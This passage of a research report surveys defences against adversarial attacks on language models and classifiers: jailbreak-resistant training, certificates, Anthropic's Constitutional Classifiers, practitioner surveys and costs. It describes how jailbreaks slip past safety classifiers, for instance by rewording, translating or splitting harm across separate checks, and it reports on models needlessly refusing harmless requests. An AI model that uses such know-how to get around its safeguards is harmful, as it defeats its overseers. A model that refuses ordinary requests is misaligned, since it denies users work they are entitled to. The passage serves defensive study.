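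*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found that when a model needlessly refuses a request, its internal activations lie on the border between those for harmful and harmless requests. This makes it hard to refuse more attacks without also refusing more ordinary questions. In experiments by Xhonneux and colleagues, stronger attacks during training also made models more robust but less useful, and the most robust models were useless.

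Adversarially trained chatbots also fail against changes much simpler than GCG. Hu and colleagues note that such a model may refuse a carefully optimised attack and then comply with a plain rewording or translation of the same request. They attribute this to the training data, because an attack thoroughly searches the area around each training prompt, but a few hundred prompts cover very little of what people might write. Their remedy is to generate more training data, as was done with pictures for CIFAR-10. Given a harmful answer, a second language model generates prompts that might lead to it, producing 1,000 for each kind of harm. They keep the 16 most effective and apply CAT to those. They report considerably better robustness than earlier methods, including LAT and MixAT.

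### Does size help?

Earlier findings on model size are mixed. In studies collected in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), chatbots trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion weights. Another study found no link between size and resistance to jailbreaks within model families from 7 to 70 billion weights. Attacks that fill the prompt with examples of bad behaviour needed fewer examples to succeed against larger models. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures attacks by the computing they need, found that size matters much more for gradient-based attacks than for reusable prompts that need little computing.

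Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran the largest controlled comparison, on classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

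They then trained the classifiers adversarially in rounds, each time attacking the current model and adding the results to a pool of examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more total computing. They were also more robust when the attack string moved from the end of the text to near the end. When it moved to the beginning, no model was reliably robust.

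At any given model size, attackers had the advantage because when the defender doubled its training compute, the attacker could restore its old success rate by less than doubling its own compute. But larger models took more compute to attack for the same defensive effort, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders might eventually gain the advantage if models keep growing.

### The preregistered study of defence costs

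Canale used the data of Howe and colleagues to ask how the cost of reaching a fixed level of robustness grows with model size. Canale registered the analysis and the decision rule before looking at any results. The assumed relation is

defence computing = a · N^α

where N is the number of weights. Every Pythia model read the same amount of text in its original training (pretraining), so pretraining compute grows in proportion to N. If α is below 1, robustness takes a shrinking share of the total as models grow.

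The target was a GCG success rate of at most 10% that lasted until the next check, with clean accuracy within two points of its starting value. The main analysis covered spam classifiers of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights, with two training runs each. All 16 runs reached the target. The best fit was α = 0.60, so a model ten times larger needs about four times as much defence compute. The defence used about 0.3% as much compute as pretraining for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest.

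| Task | Exponent α | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| Checking whether two passwords match | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Comparing the lengths of two words | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

These requirements depend on training against a strong enough attack. Howe and colleagues also trained models against random strings, a much weaker attack than GCG. None of those models reached the target at any size or on any task, and GCG still succeeded at least 15% to 35% of the time. Models trained against FGSM fail against PGD for a similar reason.

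The exponents may be too low. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5, and they strengthened the attacks more slowly for the small models. This probably inflated the estimated computing needed to defend the small models. The four smallest sizes shared one schedule, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, too wide to show whether the other exponents are too low. The target is also measured with the same attack used in training, at a fixed strength. Canale makes no claim about chatbots. Still, defending these classifiers takes little computing compared with pretraining, and the harder problem is that attackers can use a different attack from the one used in training.

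### Certificates for text

Certificates for text usually count edits instead of measuring distances. The simplest method, *erase-and-check*, uses a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. It runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens, and rejects the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful. If the filter labels a request harmful, the prompt will still be rejected after an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end, because one of the versions checked is the original request.

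Protecting against 20 added tokens takes 21 calls to the filter. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the software has to try every way of removing them, which takes 166,751 calls for three tokens in a 100-token prompt. Extra checks also cause more false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of texts would reject up to 19% of harmless prompts after 21 checks if its mistakes were independent, though in practice they would overlap a good deal.

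A second method adapts randomised smoothing by making many copies of the prompt, hiding most of the tokens in each at random, and taking a majority vote over the model's answers. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and each copy shows 10 of them. If an attacker replaces five tokens, 58% of the possible copies contain none of the replacements and are unchanged. The attacker can therefore change at most 42% of the votes, so an answer that had more than 92% keeps its majority. If 100 random copies all give the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident that its share over all possible copies is above 92%. Covering six replacements with the same confidence takes about 310 copies that all agree. Seven replacements would affect more than half of the copies, so the method couldn't guarantee even a unanimous answer.

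SmoothLLM takes a similar vote among a chatbot's responses to copies of a prompt, each with some characters changed at random. Its guarantee needs the extra assumption that an attack string stops working once enough of its characters have changed.

A third kind of certificate covers *edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. The defence takes a vote over copies of the text, after deleting each token in each copy with probability q. If an attacker replaces r tokens, a copy loses all of them with probability qʳ, and the remaining text could equally have come from the original. If the vote is unanimous, the guarantee holds as long as qʳ is more than one half. Deleting 90% of the tokens certifies six edits. The GCG attacks of Howe and colleagues added ten tokens, and covering those would require deleting over 93%, which leaves about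 seven tokens of a 100-token prompt.

A spam filter might still recognise some messages from so little text, but a chatbot can hardly answer a question it can't read. All three methods certify only a decision about the prompt, usually whether it is harmful, and not the chatbot's answer. A translation or thorough rewording also changes far more tokens than any of them covers. Lipschitz certificates don't solve these problems either, because standard attention layers have no Lipschitz constant.

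### What developers deploy instead

Developers have put much of their effort into separate classifiers that block harmful exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the AI company Anthropic. The system's "constitution" lists, in plain language, permitted topics such as explaining school chemistry and forbidden ones such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes example conversations for each topic, and Anthropic trains two classifiers on them. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the answer as it is generated and can stop it midway.

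Invited testers attacked an early version for more than 3,000 hours. They extracted some harmful information, but nobody found a *universal jailbreak*, meaning one that works for nearly all questions in a field. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version refused over 95% of attempted jailbreaks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals in real use by 0.38 percentage points.

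*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successors. Further testing had found attacks that hid the harm from two classifiers working separately, so an "exchange classifier" now reads each answer together with the question. This was more robust but needed 50% more computation. The next version added a small classifier that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

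The final version replaces the small classifier with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations that the chatbot has already computed. For a model with 27 billion weights, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations. Only 5.5% of traffic reaches the larger classifier.

| System | Computing, relative to the first row | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Requests refused in real use |
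|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The new system's overhead is 3.5% of the older system's overhead, not 3.5% of the chatbot's computing. If the older system added about 24% to that computing, as the published one did, the new one adds less than 1%. This is a rough estimate because the system in the first row isn't identical to the published one and refused far fewer requests.

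The final version of the classifiers refuses one request in 2,000, and some of those refusals are presumably correct. But they cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few users ask about. This rate isn't comparable with the refusal rates of adversarially trained chatbots, which were measured on requests phrased to resemble harmful ones.

The evidence on robustness is also weaker than the table suggests. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate they would have found about four, a difference that could be due to chance. None of the paid testers found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems, but experts outside the programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found some for the two-classifier version. Getting past the classifiers can make the answers worse. Two attacks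 on the first system lowered a chatbot's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

Constitutional Classifiers count as adversarial training only if the term is used loosely. Sharma and colleagues trained them on data that included attacks written by a language model, which was given descriptions of known jailbreaks. The method of Mądry and colleagues instead searches for the worst input against the current weights before each update. Xhonneux and colleagues classify training on a prepared collection of attacks as data augmentation because the collection doesn't adapt to the model as it learns. By that standard, Constitutional Classifiers as published are not adversarial training, and they come with no certificate either. They fit a looser definition because they learn from attacks and their developers can add new ones as testers find them. Howe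 and colleagues use the term more broadly when they call adversarial training an industry-standard way to improve robustness.

A classifier is itself a neural network that an attacker can try to fool. In studies cited by He and colleagues, small changes to a text altered the decisions of widely used safety classifiers. Their own work and that of Howe and colleagues concerns classifiers built on language models, so developers could apply adversarial training in the strict sense to these classifiers even where it would take too much computation or be too harmful for the chatbot.

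## Why do so few organisations deploy these defences?

No study seems to have counted how many organisations use adversarial training or certified defences. The existing surveys and interviews cover attacks on machine learning in general, which also include *poisoning* (tampering with the training data), copying a model and extracting private data from it. Their results suggest that few practitioners have any specific defence against such attacks and that many have never considered one.

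### What practitioners report

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and their Microsoft colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Most were large, and 22 worked in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, only three said they secured their machine learning systems. Asked which attack would harm them most, ten chose poisoning and two chose adversarial examples. Each could name only one attack, so the low number doesn't show that the others were unconcerned about adversarial examples. But only six were ready to assign staff to deal with attacks on machine learning, and one security analyst called such attacks "futuristic" compared with phishing and ordinary malware.

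Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, whom they had recruited through the freelancing site Upwork without mentioning security. Nearly half didn't know about attacks on machine learning. Only one had implemented a defence, and only one had tested a model for vulnerability to such attacks before release.

Mink and colleagues warn that their sample may not represent practitioners in general. Several participants forecast sales or government finances using data that outsiders can't easily alter, so they may be right to have no defence against adversarial examples.

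The newest study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), surveyed twelve professionals, too few to show how common their views are. It recruited some of them at a 2023 conference, so the answers may be older than the publication date suggests. About two thirds expected security measures to affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or general performance. Participants with a background in security were more concerned about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference.

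### Why they had no defence

The interviews by Mink and colleagues give the most detailed account of the reasons. Often nobody was responsible for protecting the model. Data scientists left security to the security team, which had little contact with them and didn't necessarily know about attacks on models. One participant said protecting the model was the security programmer's job. Another said nobody cared about it at the companies where they had worked.

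Projects also had short schedules, and clients rarely asked for protection against attacks they had never heard of. One participant at a defence contractor estimated that adequate protection would take three or four specialists and millions of dollars a year. Lost accuracy was another obstacle, especially in finance, where more errors can directly reduce revenue. One participant said a bank would not accept any loss of accuracy, while another thought customers would accept some loss if an attack could otherwise ruin the whole project.

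None of the participants knew of a ready-made tool, and several wished that popular machine learning libraries included defences. Yet three years earlier, Siva Kumar and colleagues had listed libraries for testing models against attacks, including CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, so part of the problem was that practitioners didn't know about the tools that existed. Many security analysts in the 2020 study also assumed that popular libraries were already secure against such attacks, and some organisations expected their cloud provider to supply robust models.

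Some practitioners misjudged how exposed they were to attack. One participant in the study by Mink and colleagues, whose company offered its models through a public interface, believed that an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems. But an attacker can send altered inputs through the interface and observe the answers, or prepare the inputs on a similar network.

### Do real attackers use adversarial examples?

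Leaving out a defence is reasonable if the attack it guards against is unlikely. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers get past machine learning systems with simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore given these defences low priority. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to software that detects network intruders. Outsiders can't see such a system's gradients and usually can't query it, but they can make simple changes to their traffic without knowing anything about the model. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks have large drawbacks in this field and achieve little.

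Attackers in other fields also have easier methods than adversarial examples. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) points out that malware authors can use standard tools to disguise a file. Someone who wants to falsify a cancer diagnosis could change the patient's record instead of subtly altering the scan.

Surveys have found few attacks of this kind. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five described attacks on machine learning, and three of these involved misleading inputs. In one, job applicants sent spam to improve their chances. The other two were image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the practitioners who reported them doubted that anyone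 had caused them on purpose. Nine of the other replies were too vague to classify, so the true number may be higher.

Raff and colleagues, whose lead author works at the security company CrowdStrike, examined eight frequently cited "real-world" cases, most of them from a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. Five of the cases involved misleading inputs:

| Target | What happened | Who did it | Remedy suggested by Raff and colleagues |
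|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government tax system | Stolen photos and deepfakes passed a face check, which allowed $77 million in fraud | Criminals | Fingerprints, registration in person or cryptographic keys |
| Cylance antivirus software | Text that the software trusted made malware look safe | Outsiders who reported it | Robust machine learning |
| Proofpoint spam filter | A copy of the filter helped to find emails that the real one would miss | Outsiders who reported it | None, because other parts of the filter still worked |
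| Face recognition | A printed patch on a hat hid the wearer's identity | Academics | Cropping the picture or having a person check it |
| Speaker verification | A sound played while someone spoke made the system accept the wrong person | Academics | Accepting only registered devices, such as a known phone number |

Of the five cases, only the tax fraud involved criminals, and they used fake video of a face rather than a slightly altered genuine picture. The attack on speaker verification is the closest to those that adversarial training is designed to stop, and such training would probably not have prevented the other four.

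### How much access attackers have

In Grosse and colleagues' 2023 survey of 271 practitioners, only 4.1% said that outsiders could both submit inputs and see the model, which a white-box attack requires. Another 34.6% said outsiders could submit inputs but not see the model.

Query limits rule out some attacks that work by repeatedly querying the model. Eight of eleven such methods in an earlier overview needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. About 29% of practitioners allowed at least 100 queries, and more than half of those set no limit. Another 15.5% allowed some queries but fewer than 100.

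These figures probably understate the exposure, because an attacker can also prepare altered inputs on a similar model. Almost half of the practitioners fine-tuned models from elsewhere. If the original is public, an attacker can download it and use it to prepare an attack. Raff and colleagues cite a study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the target succeeded at most 33% of the time, but the attacks on commercial AI systems by Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues sometimes succeeded much more often.

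### Attacks that nobody would notice

The small number of known attacks is also weak evidence that attacks are rare, because few organisations look for them. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 participants, none of whom monitored their models for attacks. Some tracked accuracy or changes in the data, some waited for customers to complain, and several didn't monitor their models at all. A successful adversarial example can look like an ordinary input that the model got wrong, so general statistics would reveal attacks only if there were many. Siva Kumar and colleagues likewise found that most security engineers couldn't detect or respond to attacks on machine learning.

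An organisation that doesn't check its errors can't tell whether one input in a hundred is an attack or one in a million, and the value of a defence depends heavily on that rate. Missing records don't show that hidden attacks are common, however, and the argument that attackers prefer easier methods still applies.

### A break-even calculation

The following calculation is this report's own arithmetic. It uses two CIFAR-10 networks listed in *VanillaBench*: the best undefended one, with 99.5% clean accuracy, and the most robust one, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. It assumes that the undefended network gets every attacked picture wrong and that all attacks stay within the 8/255 budget. For 10,000 pictures, the expected numbers of errors are:

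| Share of pictures attacked | Errors without the defence | Errors with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 640 |
| 1% | 150 | 658 |
| 7.3% | about 775 | about 775 |
| 20% | 2,040 | 1,006 |

The defence loses 5.9 points on clean pictures and gains 75.28 points on attacked ones. If an error under attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the defence pays off when the share of attacked pictures exceeds

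5.9 / (5.9 + 75.28k)

The threshold is 7.3% when k = 1, but falls to 0.08%, or about eight pictures in 10,000, when k = 100. Few organisations are likely to face attacks on 7% of their inputs, but 0.08% is plausible for a system that criminals have a reason to fool. Using a single average cost for all errors can be misleading, because approving one fraudulent payment may cost far more than delaying an honest one.

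The threshold also depends on the task. On average, the adversarially trained ImageNet networks in *VanillaBench* have 46.7% robust accuracy and lose 8.5 points of clean accuracy compared with undefended networks of the same design. For these adversarially trained networks, the threshold is about 15% when all errors are equally harmful and 0.18% when errors under attack are 100 times as harmful.

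The assumed threat model matters even more. Suppose only one attack in ten stays within the 8/255 budget, and the other nine fool both CIFAR-10 networks. The defence then prevents a tenth as many errors, so the threshold rises from 7.3% to 44%, or from 0.08% to 0.8% with the higher error cost. The calculation also treats each attacked picture separately, but some attackers need only one success. If each attempt independently has a 75% chance of being stopped, an attacker who tries five different pictures gets at least one through about 76% of the time.

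Raff and colleagues published a similar model. In their calculation, if all errors count equally, a robust model breaks even when its loss of accuracy equals the ordinary model's accuracy times the share of inputs attacked. For an ordinary model with 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, the break-even loss is 0.95 percentage points. For the two CIFAR-10 networks, their formula puts the break-even point at attacks on 5.9% of inputs instead of 7.3%, because it assumes that a robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on clean ones.

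Training and staff costs raise the threshold further. Suppose a defence adds $50,000 to the cost of a system that classifies a million pictures, and attackers alter 10% of them. With the two CIFAR-10 networks, the defence prevents about 22,000 errors, so it pays off only if each prevented error saves at least $2.25. If attackers alter 1%, the defence causes more errors than it prevents, so it isn't worth using even for free if all errors are equally costly. Raff and colleagues say robust training takes 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. That looks too high for most cases, since ten-step training on the same data takes about eight or nine times as much.

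### What organisations can use instead

Raff and colleagues recommend that most companies first change the system around the model. They can make access harder, for example by requiring a registered account or a payment card. They can also add simple rules that the model can't override, or retrain it regularly so that attackers have to keep adapting. For important decisions, they can require evidence from different sources. In the Chinese tax case, requiring a fingerprint as well as a face would have forced a criminal to defeat two unrelated checks.

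Raff and colleagues also recommend that people carefully label a random sample of inputs and compare their labels with the model's. This estimates how common attacks are, the missing number in the break-even calculation. If reviewers check about 3,800 random inputs and find no attacks, the operator can be 95% confident that the true share is below 0.08%. If the model's ordinary error rate is 0.5%, the sample would also contain about 19 ordinary mistakes, which reviewers would have to tell apart from attacks. Sampling is less useful when a single successful attack would be a disaster.

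These measures have weaknesses of their own. Query limits don't stop an attacker who prepares inputs on another model, and human checks slow a system down. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no standard benchmarks for the security of a whole system. Robust accuracy at least lets them compare defences by a number, even if it covers only one kind of attack.

### What Gmail tried and what it deployed

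*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes a rare case in which the developers of a widely used product tested adversarial training and chose something else. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file, so that a suitable malware scanner can check it. If Magika misidentifies an altered file, the file may go to the wrong scanner. Google had published Magika, including its weights, so outsiders had a copy of the network Gmail used.

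The researchers, most of them at Google, tried several defences for a private version of the network. Training a new copy from a different random start reduced the success of ten-byte attacks from about 90% to 35%. But an attacker could recover most of the lost success by training several copies and looking for changes that fooled them all. This suggests that regular retraining, as Raff and colleagues propose, may only slow a determined attacker.

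For adversarial training, the researchers altered up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes of each training file. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% to 97% with ten bytes and to below 90% with fifteen. When attackers changed more bytes than the training had allowed for, they succeeded nearly every time. Malware authors can easily do so, because they can change more than 1,000 bytes in most common file formats without affecting what the file does. The researchers dropped the method, noting that even a small loss of accuracy would affect millions of users.

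Their version was weaker than the training Mądry and colleagues introduced, because it computed the attacks against the published network instead of the current weights of the network being trained. The experiment therefore doesn't show that stronger adversarial training would have failed, although the number of bytes available to attackers would still have been a problem.

Gmail instead deployed a step that scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. The scrambling uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten. More rounds would have hidden the patterns the network needs. An attacker who doesn't know the key can't easily build a close copy of the system. In tests, attackers who had trained 512 substitute networks with other keys and could change 50 bytes succeeded only about 20% of the time. The step adds less than a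 microsecond per file.

This protection depends on keeping the key secret. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access, or one who can query the system many times, could still succeed. They aimed to make the network hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of Gmail's malware protection.

### Where robust training is in use

Confirmed deployments are rare. Raff and colleagues report that Cylance made robust machine learning part of its response to the attack on its antivirus software, but they don't say which method it used. Classifiers that guard chatbots often learn from examples of attacks, which is adversarial training only in a loose sense. Companies have reasons to keep their defences secret, so there may be more deployments than are publicly known.

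Raff and colleagues consider robust models most useful where attackers have a copy of the model or a strong reason to keep trying. Antivirus software meets both conditions, because it runs on customers' computers, where attackers can take it apart and test files against it as often as they like. Governments, banks and companies that supply models to many others also face greater risks. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on the models themselves to become more attractive as organisations fix their easier weaknesses.

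One defence designed specifically for malware detection forbids the model from using negative weights. Adding harmless text to a malicious file can then never make it look safer to the model, which would stop attacks like the one on Cylance. The guarantee covers only additions, but attackers often prefer these because they can add to a file without breaking it.

### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or to run critical infrastructure, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, and the Act names adversarial examples as one of them. But it doesn't require adversarial training or certificates, and it sets no minimum robust accuracy. A provider could therefore argue that access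 limits and monitoring are enough. The provider would find it harder to defend having no way to detect attacks, which was the situation of the practitioners interviewed by Mink and colleagues.

The Act originally required these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. One reason was that the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were late with the technical standards meant to explain in practical terms what Article 15 requires. A provider that follows the officially recognised standards is presumed to comply with the parts of the law they cover.

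The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations in March 2025. It identifies adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the main defences against adversarial examples to have held up under testing, but warns that they can reduce accuracy or require a lot of computing. The guidance is voluntary, so each organisation decides whether the protection is worth these drawbacks.
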